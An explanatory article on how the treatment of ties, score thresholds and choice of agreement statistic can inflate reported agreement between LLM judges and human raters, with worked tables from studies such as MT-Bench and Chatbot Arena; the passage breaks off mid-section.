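# How Ties, Score Thresholds and the Choice of Statistic Inflate Reported Agreement Between LLM Judges and Humans

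## How an LLM judge is checked against human raters

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that researchers use to grade or compare the outputs of other models. It receives a question, one or more answers and some instructions, and it returns a score, a label or a choice between the answers. To check whether its verdicts can be trusted, researchers collect human verdicts on the same answers and report how well the two sets match. This agreement figure depends on both the judge and how the researchers count, and a different way of counting can change it by more than twenty percentage points for the same verdicts.

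### Why models grade models

A program can check the answer to a sum or run code against tests, but it cannot check a summary, a counselling reply or a travel blog post in the same way, because many different texts would be good ones. Before LLMs, researchers relied on human raters or on formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an output shares with a reference text. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), human experts take context into account but are expensive and can be inconsistent, while the formulas are fast but do badly on tasks like story generation. An LLM judge is meant to combine the speed of a formula with something closer to an expert's reading.

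*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind much of the current practice, shows how much labour human rating takes. Six models answered 80 two-part questions, which makes 15 pairs of models and 1,200 pairs of answers for each part. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on a random portion of the pairs, while the LLM judges compared every pair. In medicine, where the rater may have to be a clinician, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the cost of expert annotation as limiting both the size of datasets and the pace of evaluation.

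The use of LLM judges has grown faster than the practice of checking them against human raters. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation. Before 2023, fewer than 1% used an LLM judge. In 2025, 46% did, compared with 43% that used human evaluation, but only 16% of that year's papers explicitly validated a judge against people. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), a smaller survey, covers 67 papers on methods for estimating a model's uncertainty. In 61 of them, an automated judge (not always an LLM) decided which answers were correct, but only 14 of those 61 compared the judge with human judgments.

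### Two ways to get a verdict

In pairwise judging, the judge receives two answers to the same question, A and B, and returns A, B or tie. In pointwise scoring, the judge receives one answer at a time and scores it, say from 1 to 10. Researchers then compare the scores, so an 8 beats a 7 and two 8s tie.

In pairwise judging, the number of pairs grows quickly as models are added, from 15 for six models to 325 for 26. Pointwise scoring needs only one score per answer, however many models there are. Zheng and colleagues point out that pointwise scoring may miss a subtle difference between two particular answers, and that the scores may shift when researchers switch to another judge model.

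A tie is a verdict that neither answer is better. A rater or a judge may state it outright, or it may result from two equal scores. LLM judges often favour an answer because of its position, so researchers also run each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdict flips. Not every study allows ties. Gu and colleagues describe set-ups with two options, which force a choice, with three, which add a tie, and with four, which separate ties between good answers from ties between bad ones.

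Some judges give a yes or no on a single output, such as whether a reply breaks a rule, rather than comparing outputs. Ties do not arise there, but a judge may be allowed to decline to assess an item. Researchers must then decide how to treat the undecided items, much as they do with ties.

### The validation study, step by step

A validation study compares a judge's verdicts with human verdicts on the same items. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) places it at the end of the usual workflow. Researchers decide what to evaluate and by which criteria, build the judge, tune its prompt and settings, score everything, and then report how well the scores match a reference they chose. The comparison takes five steps, and each involves a choice that can raise the reported agreement.

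1. Collect human verdicts. People rate a sample of the items. If several people rate each item, the researchers have to decide what counts as the human answer. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on AI agents for caregiving, uses the majority among three annotators. A looser standard gives a higher figure: Li and colleagues cite a medical study in which one judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

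2. Collect judge verdicts. The judge grades the same items, under a prompt that may or may not offer a tie. Researchers who try many prompts and keep the one that best fits the human verdicts will get a flattering figure if they then report agreement on those same items. Chehbouni and colleagues ask for a record of which models, prompts and settings the researchers tried, and of whether the test set contained hard cases.

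3. Convert both to a common form. Human and judge verdicts often start out in different formats. In the benchmark that Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026) present in *ReFigBench*, AI agents rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. Human annotators choose between two slides or call a tie, while the judge marks each slide separately out of 100. To compare such verdicts item by item, somebody has to decide whether 71 against 70 is a win or a tie, and agreement can rise or fall with the threshold.

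4. Drop or keep items. Researchers may remove the comparisons that the humans tied, those that the judge tied, those that either side tied, or those with only a small gap between the scores. The comparisons that remain are usually easier, so agreement usually goes up.

5. Compute a statistic. The simplest is the share of items with matching verdicts. Others, such as Cohen's kappa, correct for the matches that chance alone would produce, or measure whether human and judge put the answers in the same order. The same verdicts give a different number under each.

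Of these choices, only the judge and the prompt affect what the judge does. The others determine which verdicts are counted and what counts as a match. A high agreement figure does not imply that researchers were trying to get one. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) audited 24 papers and found that researchers almost never present their handling of ties as a deliberate choice.

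### One hundred comparisons

An invented example makes the choices easier to follow. A human rater and an LLM judge look at the same 100 pairs of answers, and each returns A, B or tie for every pair. A three-way table sets the human verdicts against the judge's:

| | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: A | 30 | 4 | 6 | 40 |
| Human: B | 4 | 30 | 6 | 40 |
| Human: tie | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
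| Total | 42 | 42 | 16 | 100 |

The first row covers the 40 comparisons in which the human chose A. The judge returned A in 30 of them, B in 4 and a tie in 6.

All-pairs agreement is the share of all comparisons on which human and judge give the same one of the three verdicts. Those matches lie on the diagonal of the table:

(30 + 30 + 4) / 100 = 64%

In 8 of the other 36 comparisons, the judge picked the answer that the human had rejected. In the remaining 28, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. The human and the judge called ties at similar rates, 20 times and 16 times, but they both called a tie on the same comparison only 4 times.

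All-pairs agreement counts a reversed verdict and a one-sided tie as equally wrong. That is reasonable, but one can also defend treating a one-sided tie as half right, as no real error, or as no evidence either way, and each choice leads to a different calculation. For this one table, defensible calculations range from 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, to 92%. These figures are on different scales, so a reader who sees only one of them can't tell how it relates to the 64%. Results also vary in real data, where Zheng and colleagues reported 66% agreement between the model GPT-4 and human experts with ties included and 85% without them.

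Any agreement figure that leaves comparisons out needs to be reported with its coverage, the share of comparisons that remain. All-pairs agreement has a coverage of 100%. If the researchers remove the 20 comparisons that the human tied, coverage falls to 80%. If they remove every comparison that the human or the judge tied, 68 of the 100 remain, and the agreement figure covers only cases in which both picked a winner.

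Rao and Callison-Burch argue that excluding items changes what a score measures. The score on the remaining items equals the score on the full set only under assumptions about which items were excluded, the simplest being that they are missing at random. Their argument concerns judges that may answer "cannot assess", but it also applies to ties. Ties are probably not missing at random, because people tend to call a tie when two answers are hard to separate. Identical scores also don't show that two judges are equally good if one score covers 95% of the items and the other covers 60%.

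### What researchers use the figure for

Researchers use agreement on a small sample to justify giving the judge a much larger job, most often scoring a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its judges with labels from five experts, finds that the judges agree with the experts about as much as the experts agree with each other, and concludes that this "supports using the judges to score the benchmark at scale".

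Safety evaluations rely on the same kind of evidence. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots flatter users, hide that they are AI systems or encourage emotional dependence. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.6, gave more than 91,000 verdicts on replies from 26 models, which were then ranked by violation rate, from 13.8% to 67.3%. Human annotators checked the judge on 270 replies. The judge agreed with them on 86.7% of a first sample of 90 and on 82.2% of a second sample of 180, which had equal numbers of replies for each rule. Most papers don't report a second sample, and the gap between these two suggests that the mix of items affects agreement even when there are no ties.

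Gu and colleagues list reward models among the roles of an LLM judge. A reward model scores a model's outputs during training, and training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A judge's errors in a benchmark distort the results, but when the judge is used as a reward model, the model being trained can learn those errors.

Researchers phrase the result in quite different ways. *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical search, uses a judge to decide which of two documents is more relevant to a query. The judge agreed with human annotators 78.0% of the time on a sample of 200, and the paper calls the judge "a reliable proxy for expert relevance judgments in this setting".

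*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) studies AI assistants that ask clarifying questions. Its annotators compared 96 pairs of answers and marked 39 as equally good. On the other 57, the judge's scores agreed with the human preference in 41 cases, or 72% (95% confidence interval 59% to 82%). The paper takes this as evidence that the judge tracks human judgments of quality when an annotator perceives a difference. That condition matters because the 72% excludes the 39 ties and so covers only 59% of the pairs.

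## Where ties come from and what they mean

The 39 pairs that annotators marked as equally good in the study of clarifying questions are the simplest kind of tie, in which people compared two answers and preferred neither. In a three-way table, they look the same as the judge's ties, which come from a flipped verdict or equal scores and mean something quite different.

### Ties that people call

Chatbot Arena is a website where users ask two unnamed models a question, then vote for the better answer or a draw. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 160,000 of these "battles" in three datasets covering text chat, web search and images. Draws made up roughly 30–40% of each dataset.

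That figure probably includes votes that both answers were bad. In Search Arena, the web-search version, "both bad" is a separate option. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) reports 20.5% ordinary ties and another 11.4% "both bad" among 5,103 battles with a single question and reply. People choose ties less often in some other settings. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a collection of 13,952 comparisons of written arguments in which the human tie rate was 14–18%, depending on the criterion.

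To find out when people call a draw, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the questions from 3,000 text battles for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely than the baseline for questions with a difficulty of 0 (risk ratio 1.37) and 35% more likely for questions with a subjectivity of 0 (risk ratio 1.35). This is probably because both models tend to get a question right when any model can answer it or it has one right answer. Most ratings between the extremes made no significant difference.

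The evidence conflicts on whether ties are more common when two models are about equally good. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, looked at pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 decided votes. The margin for each pair was the winner's share of the decided votes minus one half, so a 60–40 split has a margin of 0.1. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all pairs and 21.1% across pairs with a margin of 0.1 or less. The correlation between tie rate and margin was −0.575. Tang and colleagues found that the gap between two models' overall ratings barely predicted draws. The risk ratio stayed near 1 except for the widest tenth of gaps, where it fell to 0.89–0.96.

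Both results can be true. If two models have the same overall rating because one is better at code and the other at prose, they may seldom tie on any particular question. Lee's margin comes from direct contests between the two models, so it is closer to what a voter sees. But his main analysis has only 34 pairs of models, and only six of them have margins that small. Neither study measured how close the two *answers* were, which matters most for a judge.

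A human tie tests whether the judge can recognise that neither answer is better. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept human ties as a full third label for this reason. Its annotators compared two copies of the same chatbot reply with an advertisement in different places, so having no preference was a sensible response.

### Ties that the judge calls

LLM judges differ widely in how often they call a tie. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues gave the Search Arena battles to GPT-4.1 and asked for A, B or tie. It called a tie on 4.25% of them, while people had voted "tie" or "both bad" on 31.9%. It must therefore have picked a winner in more than 85% of the battles that people tied, even if all its own ties were among them. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Mistral-7B, one of the 12 models tested, called ties on up to 92% of comparisons when asked to reason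 step by step.

The instructions explain some of this. The Search Arena prompt reserved ties for answers that cite the same sources and give nearly identical information. Ai and colleagues told their judges to choose a tie whenever they were uncertain, so those ties may only reflect the judge's doubt and not any similarity between the answers.

A judge that rarely calls ties has to pick a winner in close cases, and it will pick the wrong one more often. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with an automatic method that lists the facts a good answer should contain, scores each answer by how many it covers, and declares a tie if the scores differ by no more than 0.07. For battles in which the human voter chose a winner, the counts were:

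| | Same winner as the human | Opposite winner | Share correct when a winner was picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 2,298 | 1,102 | 67.6% |
| Fact-counting method | 1,862 | 817 | 69.5% |

GPT-4.1 reversed the human preference 285 more times than the fact-counting method did, which the paper attributes to GPT-4.1's reluctance to call ties. But it also picked the same winner as the human 436 more times. The percentages in the last column, calculated from these counts, slightly favour the fact-counting method because they exclude the battles it tied. GPT-4.1 would be the better choice for finding as many winners as possible, but not for someone who mainly wants to avoid reversals. Its all-pairs agreement across the 5,103 battles can't have been higher than 50%, since it missed nearly all the human ties.

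Researchers can also create ties by trying to remove a bias. Judges tend to favour answers that look well sourced, so a common remedy is to tell them to ignore citations and formatting. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested what else this does. They wrote five prompts of increasing strictness and tried them on three sorts of pairs:

- **Equivalent answers**, where one answer had citations added but the content was the same. A tie is correct here.
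- **Borderline pairs**, where the plain answer was slightly more specific. Two annotators both preferred it in only 1 of 100 pairs, and mostly called ties.
- **Pairs with a moderate gap**, where both answers reached the right conclusion but the one with citations left out a necessary step. Both annotators preferred the plain answer in 91 of 100 pairs.

The strict prompts worked as intended on equivalent answers. GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time under the ordinary prompt and always called a tie under the strictest. On borderline pairs, the judges called nearly every pair a tie under the prompts between these two, much as the annotators had.

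Problems arose when the gap between answers was moderate. The fourth prompt put correctness first but explicitly let the judge use completeness to separate two correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still called a tie in 28.5% of its verdicts, and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 21.0%. Very few of these ties matched human ones; people had tied about five of the 42 pairs that Claude tied. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the better answer 2% of the time, down from 100%, but this drop is less meaningful than it seems because that prompt required a tie whenever both final answers were correct.

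A check on plainly wrong answers would not have caught the problem, since accuracy on those stayed at 93% or higher. Zhao and colleagues recovered almost all the lost verdicts by splitting the work into two calls. The first reduces each answer to a plain record of claims, reasoning and gaps, and the second compares the records. With this method, five judges chose the better answer in 96.5–100% of cases. However, the first call does some of the judging, because it notes what is missing. The researchers also built many of the pairs from templates, so the rates may not hold for ordinary answers. Even there, though, a judge's tie rate probably depends on its prompt as well as on the answers.

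### Verdicts that flip with the order

When an LLM judge picks a different winner after the order of the two answers is swapped, researchers record the result as a tie, even though the judge picked a winner both times.

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how common such ties can be. The researchers asked four small open models which of two passages better answered a search query. Human assessors had graded the passages, and the researchers paired only passages from different quality classes, so every pair had a better passage. The models had no tie option. Between 24% and 45% of verdicts flipped when the passages were swapped, and the researchers counted these as ties. Flips were more frequent on harder pairs, but they occurred in nearly a third of cases even when one passage was among the best and the other was irrelevant.

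For the model Qwen-3-8B on the 2019 data, 50.6% of pairs came out right in both orders, 4.0% came out wrong in both, and 45.4% flipped. Counting flips as misses gives an accuracy of 50.6%. Leaving them out gives

50.6 / (50.6 + 4.0) = 93%

Across all four models and two datasets, accuracy was 50–61% with the flips and 85–93% without them.

Yu and colleagues interpret a flip as a sign that the model treats the two passages as equally relevant. That is doubtful. In about three quarters of the flipped pairs, the model assigned more than 95% probability to its choice in *both* orders, which doesn't look like indifference. (The same models were about as confident when they were wrong, so their confidence may not mean much either way.)

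A flip does show that the verdict carries little information. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) ran four small open judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark that specifies which answer is better. Swapping the order of the answers flipped between 31% and 50% of verdicts. Verdicts that held in both orders matched the benchmark 60–69% of the time. When a verdict flipped, the one from the original order was right 47–51% of the time, which is about chance. On a subset of 100 pairs, swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 verdicts while repeating the same order changed none, so random variation in the judge did not cause the flips.

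There is a good case for not counting a verdict as a win for either side if it flips when the answers swap places. But calling it a tie counts the judge's failure together with considered verdicts that two answers are equal. The number of these ties can also change while the answers stay the same. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) pools four votes per pair, from two prompts and two orders, and separates the 2–2 splits caused by answer order from those in which the two prompts disagree. When the researchers pushed the model Gemma towards the first position, splits in which it always chose whichever answer came first rose from 5.9% to 14.3% of pooled votes.

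Larger models also give inconsistent verdicts after a swap. Across the eight frontier judges that Ai and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, this happened in 31% of comparisons on average, and in 24% for the most stable judge. Moving an advertisement is a subtle change, so these rates may be higher than they would be for ordinary answers. They also include cases where a tie became a win. In a more general test on 1,120 pairs, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistency rates from 25% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 76% for Llama3-8B.

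### Scores that happen to be equal

In pointwise scoring, the judge scores each answer separately, so a tie doesn't mean it compared two answers and found them equal. Ties arise because the judge uses few of the available scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes how judges on a 1–10 scale often give good answers scores above 8 and worse answers only slightly lower ones. A scale with more scores doesn't necessarily help. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 tied 67% of pairs on a 0–100 scale.

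An LLM judge may give two answers the same score even when its probabilities favor one of them. Before printing a score, the model assigns a probability to each possible score, and researchers usually keep only the most probable one. Suppose it gives one answer a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and another answer a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7. Both receive an 8, but their probability-weighted averages are 8.4 and 7.6.

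Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much information is lost in this way. They used RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs with a nine-point scale and on 20% with a 99-point scale. Within those tied pairs, the probability-weighted average score picked the better answer 72–73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the finer scale did reduce ties, from 35% to 24%, and the average was right in about 70% of them. Most of these ties therefore result more from how researchers read the score than from the judge's inability to distinguish the answers.

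Human ratings produce ties in the same way. *BayesJudge* (2026) converts ratings of summaries into 8,000 pairwise judgments, of which 14.7% are ties.

### What removing ties takes out

Human ties are more frequent on very easy and highly objective questions. Even when a question is easy to answer, two good answers to it can be very hard to tell apart. Removing human ties therefore shifts a validation study towards questions on which models differ visibly, and the agreement figure then describes the judge only on those questions.

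Removing the judge's ties is a bigger problem because the judge's own verdicts then affect which comparisons count. In the table of 100 comparisons, the judge tied 16, and the human chose a winner in 12 of those. If those 12 ties were flips, removing them hides 12 failures by the judge. Two judges that flip on different pairs would also be scored on different comparisons, even if both started from the same 100.

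It can still be reasonable to leave ties out, because some annotators may press "tie" out of boredom or without reading to the end, and matching those ties doesn't make an LLM judge any better. It is hard to know how often this happens. Ai and colleagues guarded against it by including questions with checkable answers and replacing the annotations that failed. In the *BayesJudge* data, experts tied slightly more often than crowdworkers (15.9% against 13.9%). This is only weak evidence that carelessness isn't the main cause of ties, because careless raters may give random scores instead.

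Tang and colleagues offer the best evidence that ties can be uninformative. Arenas use rating systems like the one in chess, in which a draw pulls the two players' ratings together. The researchers went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating them. Skipping the update after draws improved prediction accuracy by a relative 1–3% for most of the rating systems. Skipping the same number of battles at random made almost no difference, so the improvement came from ignoring draws.

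This is a good reason to doubt that a draw means two models are equally strong, but a weaker reason to remove ties from a validation study, where the judge compares two particular answers. Two models of very different strength can both give the capital of France correctly, and a judge that prefers one of those answers has still made a mistake. Tang and colleagues also ignored draws only when updating the ratings, and kept them among the results that the ratings had to predict.

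## Dropping ties or giving them credit

All-pairs agreement is a weighted average of two figures, the agreement on the comparisons that researchers keep and the agreement on those they drop:

all-pairs agreement = coverage × agreement on kept pairs + (1 − coverage) × agreement on dropped pairs

In the table of 100 comparisons, 68 remain once researchers remove every comparison that the human or the judge tied. The two sides chose the same winner in 60 of those 68. In the other 32, they could only agree by both calling a tie, which happened 4 times:

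0.68 × 60/68 + 0.32 × 4/32 = 0.60 + 0.04 = 64%

Agreement is 88% on the kept pairs and 12.5% on the dropped ones. Leaving out the dropped pairs raises reported agreement by 24 percentage points without changing any verdicts.

A reader can also use the equation to work out the agreement on the dropped comparisons when a paper doesn't report it, as long as the paper gives the agreement with and without ties and the number of comparisons behind each.

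### Six ways to count the same verdicts

"We excluded ties" can mean three things, and researchers can also keep ties and give them credit. The table below applies six rules to the same 100 comparisons. Its last two columns show how two useless judges would score against the same human verdicts. One always calls a tie, and the other always picks a winner by tossing a coin.

| Rule | Calculation | Agreement | Always a tie | Coin toss |
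|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything (all-pairs agreement) | 64/100 | 64% | 20% | 40% |
| Drop human ties | 60/80 | 75% | 0% | 50% |
| Drop judge ties | 60/84 | 71% | nothing left | 40% |
| Drop comparisons that either side tied | 60/68 | 88% | nothing left | 50% |
| Half credit for a tie by one side only | (64 + 14)/100 | 78% | 60% | 50% |
| Count only opposite winners as disagreement | 92/100 | 92% | 100% | 60% |

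If researchers drop only the human's ties, the 12 comparisons that only the judge tied still count as disagreements. If they drop only the judge's ties, the 16 comparisons that only the human tied still count as disagreements. Dropping both removes all 28 of these disagreements, which is why that agreement figure is so much higher than the other two.

Fan and colleagues dropped only the human ties when they validated their judge of reconstructed scientific figures. The judge preferred the same slide as the annotator in 72.4% of the 2,990 comparisons in which the annotator chose a winner. With all 4,270 comparisons included, and a judge tie defined as two equal scores, agreement was 51.2%, so the judge agreed with the annotators on only about 2% of the 1,280 comparisons that they tied. This is largely because the judge scores out of 100 and seldom gives two slides the same score, which is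 also the researchers' reason for treating 72.4% as their main measure of reliability. That is a fair reason to distrust the 51.2%, but the main measure gives no information about the 30% of comparisons that the annotators tied.

Giving ties half credit is less common. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of real work tasks, compares a model's finished work with a professional's. A human grader and an automated grader each give 1 if they prefer the model's work, 0 if they prefer the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement on a sample is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two scores, so it is 0.5 when only one grader gives a tie. On this measure, agreement was 65.7% between the automated grader and human experts, and 70.8% between the experts themselves.

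These figures should be compared with a different baseline from the one used for all-pairs agreement. A grader that called everything a tie would score at least 50% under half credit, and more if the humans often called ties too. So 65.7% agreement with half credit is a weaker result than 65.7% without it.

### MT-Bench: 66% or 85%

The best-known example of the gap comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. They gave human raters instructions similar to GPT-4's, also asked them to use the tie button sparingly, and had each rater judge at least 20 questions.

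The researchers computed agreement in two setups. S1 includes every vote, with flipped verdicts counted as ties. S2 includes only the votes in which both sides picked a winner. Two judges guessing at random would agree 33% of the time in S1 and 50% in S2, so agreement differs between the setups partly because S2 has fewer possible verdicts.

The table below shows agreement with the human experts on the first part of each question. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages and vote counts.

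| Compared with a human expert | S1, with ties | S2, without ties | Coverage | Agreement on dropped votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, pairwise | 66% of 1,343 | 85% of 859 | 64% | 32% |
| GPT-4, pointwise | 60% of 1,280 | 85% of 739 | 58% | 26% |
| Claude-v1, pairwise | 54% of 1,341 | 85% of 648 | 48% | 25% |
| Another human expert | 63% of 721 | 81% of 479 | 66% | 27% |

For pairwise GPT-4, 66% of 1,343 votes is about 886 matches, and 85% of 859 is about 730. That leaves about 156 matches among the 484 dropped votes, or 32%. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true figure could be from 30% to 35%. The calculation assumes that every vote had equal weight.

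GPT-4 and the experts agreed on 32% of the dropped votes, which is above the 20% expected from random guessing. This chance level is lower than the one-in-three level for S1 because the two sides can agree on a dropped vote only if both call a tie. Two random guessers would both call a tie in one comparison out of nine, and at least one of them would do so in five out of nine, so they would agree on one in five of the dropped votes.

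GPT-4's ties also coincided with the expert's more often than chance would explain. Both called a tie on about 12% of all votes, while independent ties at the same overall rates would have coincided on at most 6%. Still, in about two thirds of the dropped votes, one picked a winner and the other called a tie.

The paper's abstract says that strong judges such as GPT-4 achieve "over 80% agreement" with human preferences, the same level as between humans. This is the S2 figure, and the abstract doesn't mention that it leaves out ties or that it covers 64% of the votes.

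The S2 column also hides differences between judges. GPT-4 in pairwise mode, GPT-4 in pointwise mode and Claude-v1 all agree with the experts 85% of the time in S2, but their S1 rates span 12 points. Claude-v1's 85% is based on fewer than half the votes, probably in part because its verdicts are sensitive to the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues showed the judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders, Claude-v1 gave consistent verdicts for 23.8% of the pairs and GPT-4 for 65.0%.

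### Chatbot Arena: two judges that look alike

Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on about 3,000 user votes from Chatbot Arena. The last two columns are again derived.

| Judge compared with users | With ties | Without ties | Coverage | Agreement on dropped votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, pairwise | 64% of 3,066 | 87% of 1,944 | 63% | 24% |
| GPT-4, pointwise | 60% of 2,968 | 85% of 1,761 | 59% | 24% |
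| GPT-3.5, pairwise | 54% of 3,061 | 83% of 1,567 | 51% | 24% |
| Claude-v1, pairwise | 53% of 3,062 | 84% of 1,475 | 48% | 24% |

GPT-4's agreement with humans is 11 points higher than Claude-v1's when ties are included, but only 3 points higher when they are dropped. Agreement on the dropped votes is about the same for every judge, so the wider gap comes mostly from coverage. If Claude-v1 had GPT-4's coverage but kept its own agreement rates, its all-pairs agreement would be about 62%, which would close 9 of the 11 points.

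GPT-4 chose the same winner as the user about 1,690 times and the opposite winner about 250 times. For Claude-v1, the counts were about 1,240 and 240. GPT-4 therefore matched about 450 more votes, with roughly the same number of reversals. That difference matters when choosing between the two judges, but it is barely visible in the S2 percentages.

Zheng and colleagues observe that GPT-4 has many more non-tied votes than the other judges and suffers less from position bias, and that the others "also perform well when they give an affirmative answer". Readers can see this pattern because the paper reports vote counts beneath its percentages.

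The same paper shows how a tie-excluded figure can support a claim that one model could replace another. The researchers trained Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on 20,000 Arena votes and tested it on the same 3,000 votes as the other judges. It agreed with users 56.8% of the time with ties included and 85.5% with them excluded. They concluded that it had strong potential as a cheap replacement for closed models. It was only 1.5 points behind pairwise GPT-4 when ties were excluded, but about 7 points behind when they were included.

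### When the least consistent judge comes out on top

In the 2026 study of search passages by Yu and colleagues, where every tie was a flipped verdict, leaving out ties almost reverses the order of the judges. These are the results on the 2019 data, with the half-credit column calculated from the others:

| Judge | Right in both orders | Flipped | Wrong in both orders | Accuracy without flips | Accuracy with half credit |
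|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.6% | 32.0% | 10.4% | 84.7% | 73.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.6% | 7.9% | 87.8% | 74.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 50.6% | 45.4% | 4.0% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 50.4% | 43.7% | 5.9% | 89.5% | 72.2% |

Llama comes first when flips count as misses and last when they are left out. Qwen has the highest accuracy without flips and also flips most often. On the 2020 data, its accuracy rises from 54.4% to 93.1% when the flips are removed. (The paper gives Llama a tie rate of 23.8% on that data, the lowest in the study, but this is probably a misprint. Llama was right on 60.0% of pairs and wrong on 10.2%, which leaves 29.8%.)

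A flipped verdict is right in one order and wrong in the other, so giving it half credit yields the accuracy expected from asking the judge about each pair once, in a random order. By that measure, the four judges are nearly equal, at 72–74%. Qwen's 93% mostly reflects how many of its verdicts the two-order check removes.

That filter can still be useful. Someone who can tolerate an undecided result on 45% of pairs, but not a wrong winner, should prefer Qwen to Llama, because Qwen was consistently wrong on 4% of pairs and Llama on 10%. But Yu and colleagues go further, writing that "all models exhibit strong reliability" once ties are excluded. A judge that contradicts itself on a third to nearly half of the pairs isn't reliable in the ordinary sense.

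The comparisons left after dropping ties can also be much easier than the rest. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, tested the small model GPT-4.1-nano as a judge, treating GPT-5's verdicts as correct. Each of 49 comparisons paired a base model's answer with one from one of three variants. The judge's scores tied in 23 comparisons. In the other 26, the judge agreed with GPT-5 22 times, or 84.6%.

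Of those 26 comparisons, 18 involved a variant labelled "unhelpful", and the judge got all of them right. For the other two variants, it picked a winner in only 8 of 29 comparisons and was right in 4, which is no better than guessing. Eight comparisons are too few to prove much, but the 84.6% clearly depends on how many unhelpful answers the test contained. Sood also reports the tie rate and a half-credit figure of 0.684, and argues that a judge's ties on close pairs are information worth keeping.

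### Counting a tie as agreement

The most generous rule counts a tie as compatible with any verdict. De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues (2025), in *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews*, applied it when comparing two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. No human raters took part, but the arithmetic would be the same if one judge were a person.

The researchers generated job interviews either with a single prompt that produced the whole interview or with two AI agents playing the interviewer and the candidate. They used both methods with both models, which gave four interviews for each of 100 job histories. The judges compared the interviews in pairs, in both orders, and either chose the one less likely to be AI-generated or declared a tie.

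For the two-agent interviews by GPT-4o and by Llama 3.3, the judges gave the same verdict 30.5% of the time. Counting every tie as agreement raised this to 86.5%, and raised the average across all six types of comparison from 55% to 92%. De Baer and colleagues conclude that agreement is high when the calculation allows for the judges' uncertainty.

The 86.5% counts every comparison in which the judges did not pick opposite winners. That includes the 56% in which one picked a winner and the other called a tie, so their verdicts matched in only 30.5%. Leaving ties out would lower agreement to at most 69%. It would reach that level only if none of the matching verdicts were ties, in which case the judges would have picked the same winner in 30.5% of comparisons and opposite winners in 13.5%, for an agreement rate of 30.5/44.

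Chance also produces high figures under this rule. Overall, GPT-4o called ties in 32% of comparisons and Llama 3.3 in 17%. Two judges that tied independently at those rates, and chose winners at random the rest of the time, would pick opposite winners in about 28% of comparisons. The rule would count the other 72% as agreement, so the baseline for the reported figures is 72% rather than zero. The average of 92% is well above that, which suggests that the judges do agree to some extent on which interview is better.

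Ties are also hard to treat as harmless because they affect the study's results. De Baer and colleagues define a method's win rate as its wins divided by all its comparisons, including ties, so each tie lowers the win rate of both sides. The two-agent method won 71% of its comparisons according to GPT-4o and 86% according to Llama 3.3. Both judges favored this method, and their different tie rates probably explain part of the gap between the two win rates.

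### Each rule answers a different question

Rao and Callison-Burch illustrate their point that exclusion changes what a score measures with a judge that decides whether an answer meets a criterion and may also reply "cannot assess". The human rater has the same three options:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Judge: cannot assess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: met | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| Human: not met | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
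| Human: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 |

Researchers commonly exclude every item on which either side abstained, recode each abstention as "not met", or keep "cannot assess" as a third class. The table below gives the accuracy and Cohen's kappa for each method. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

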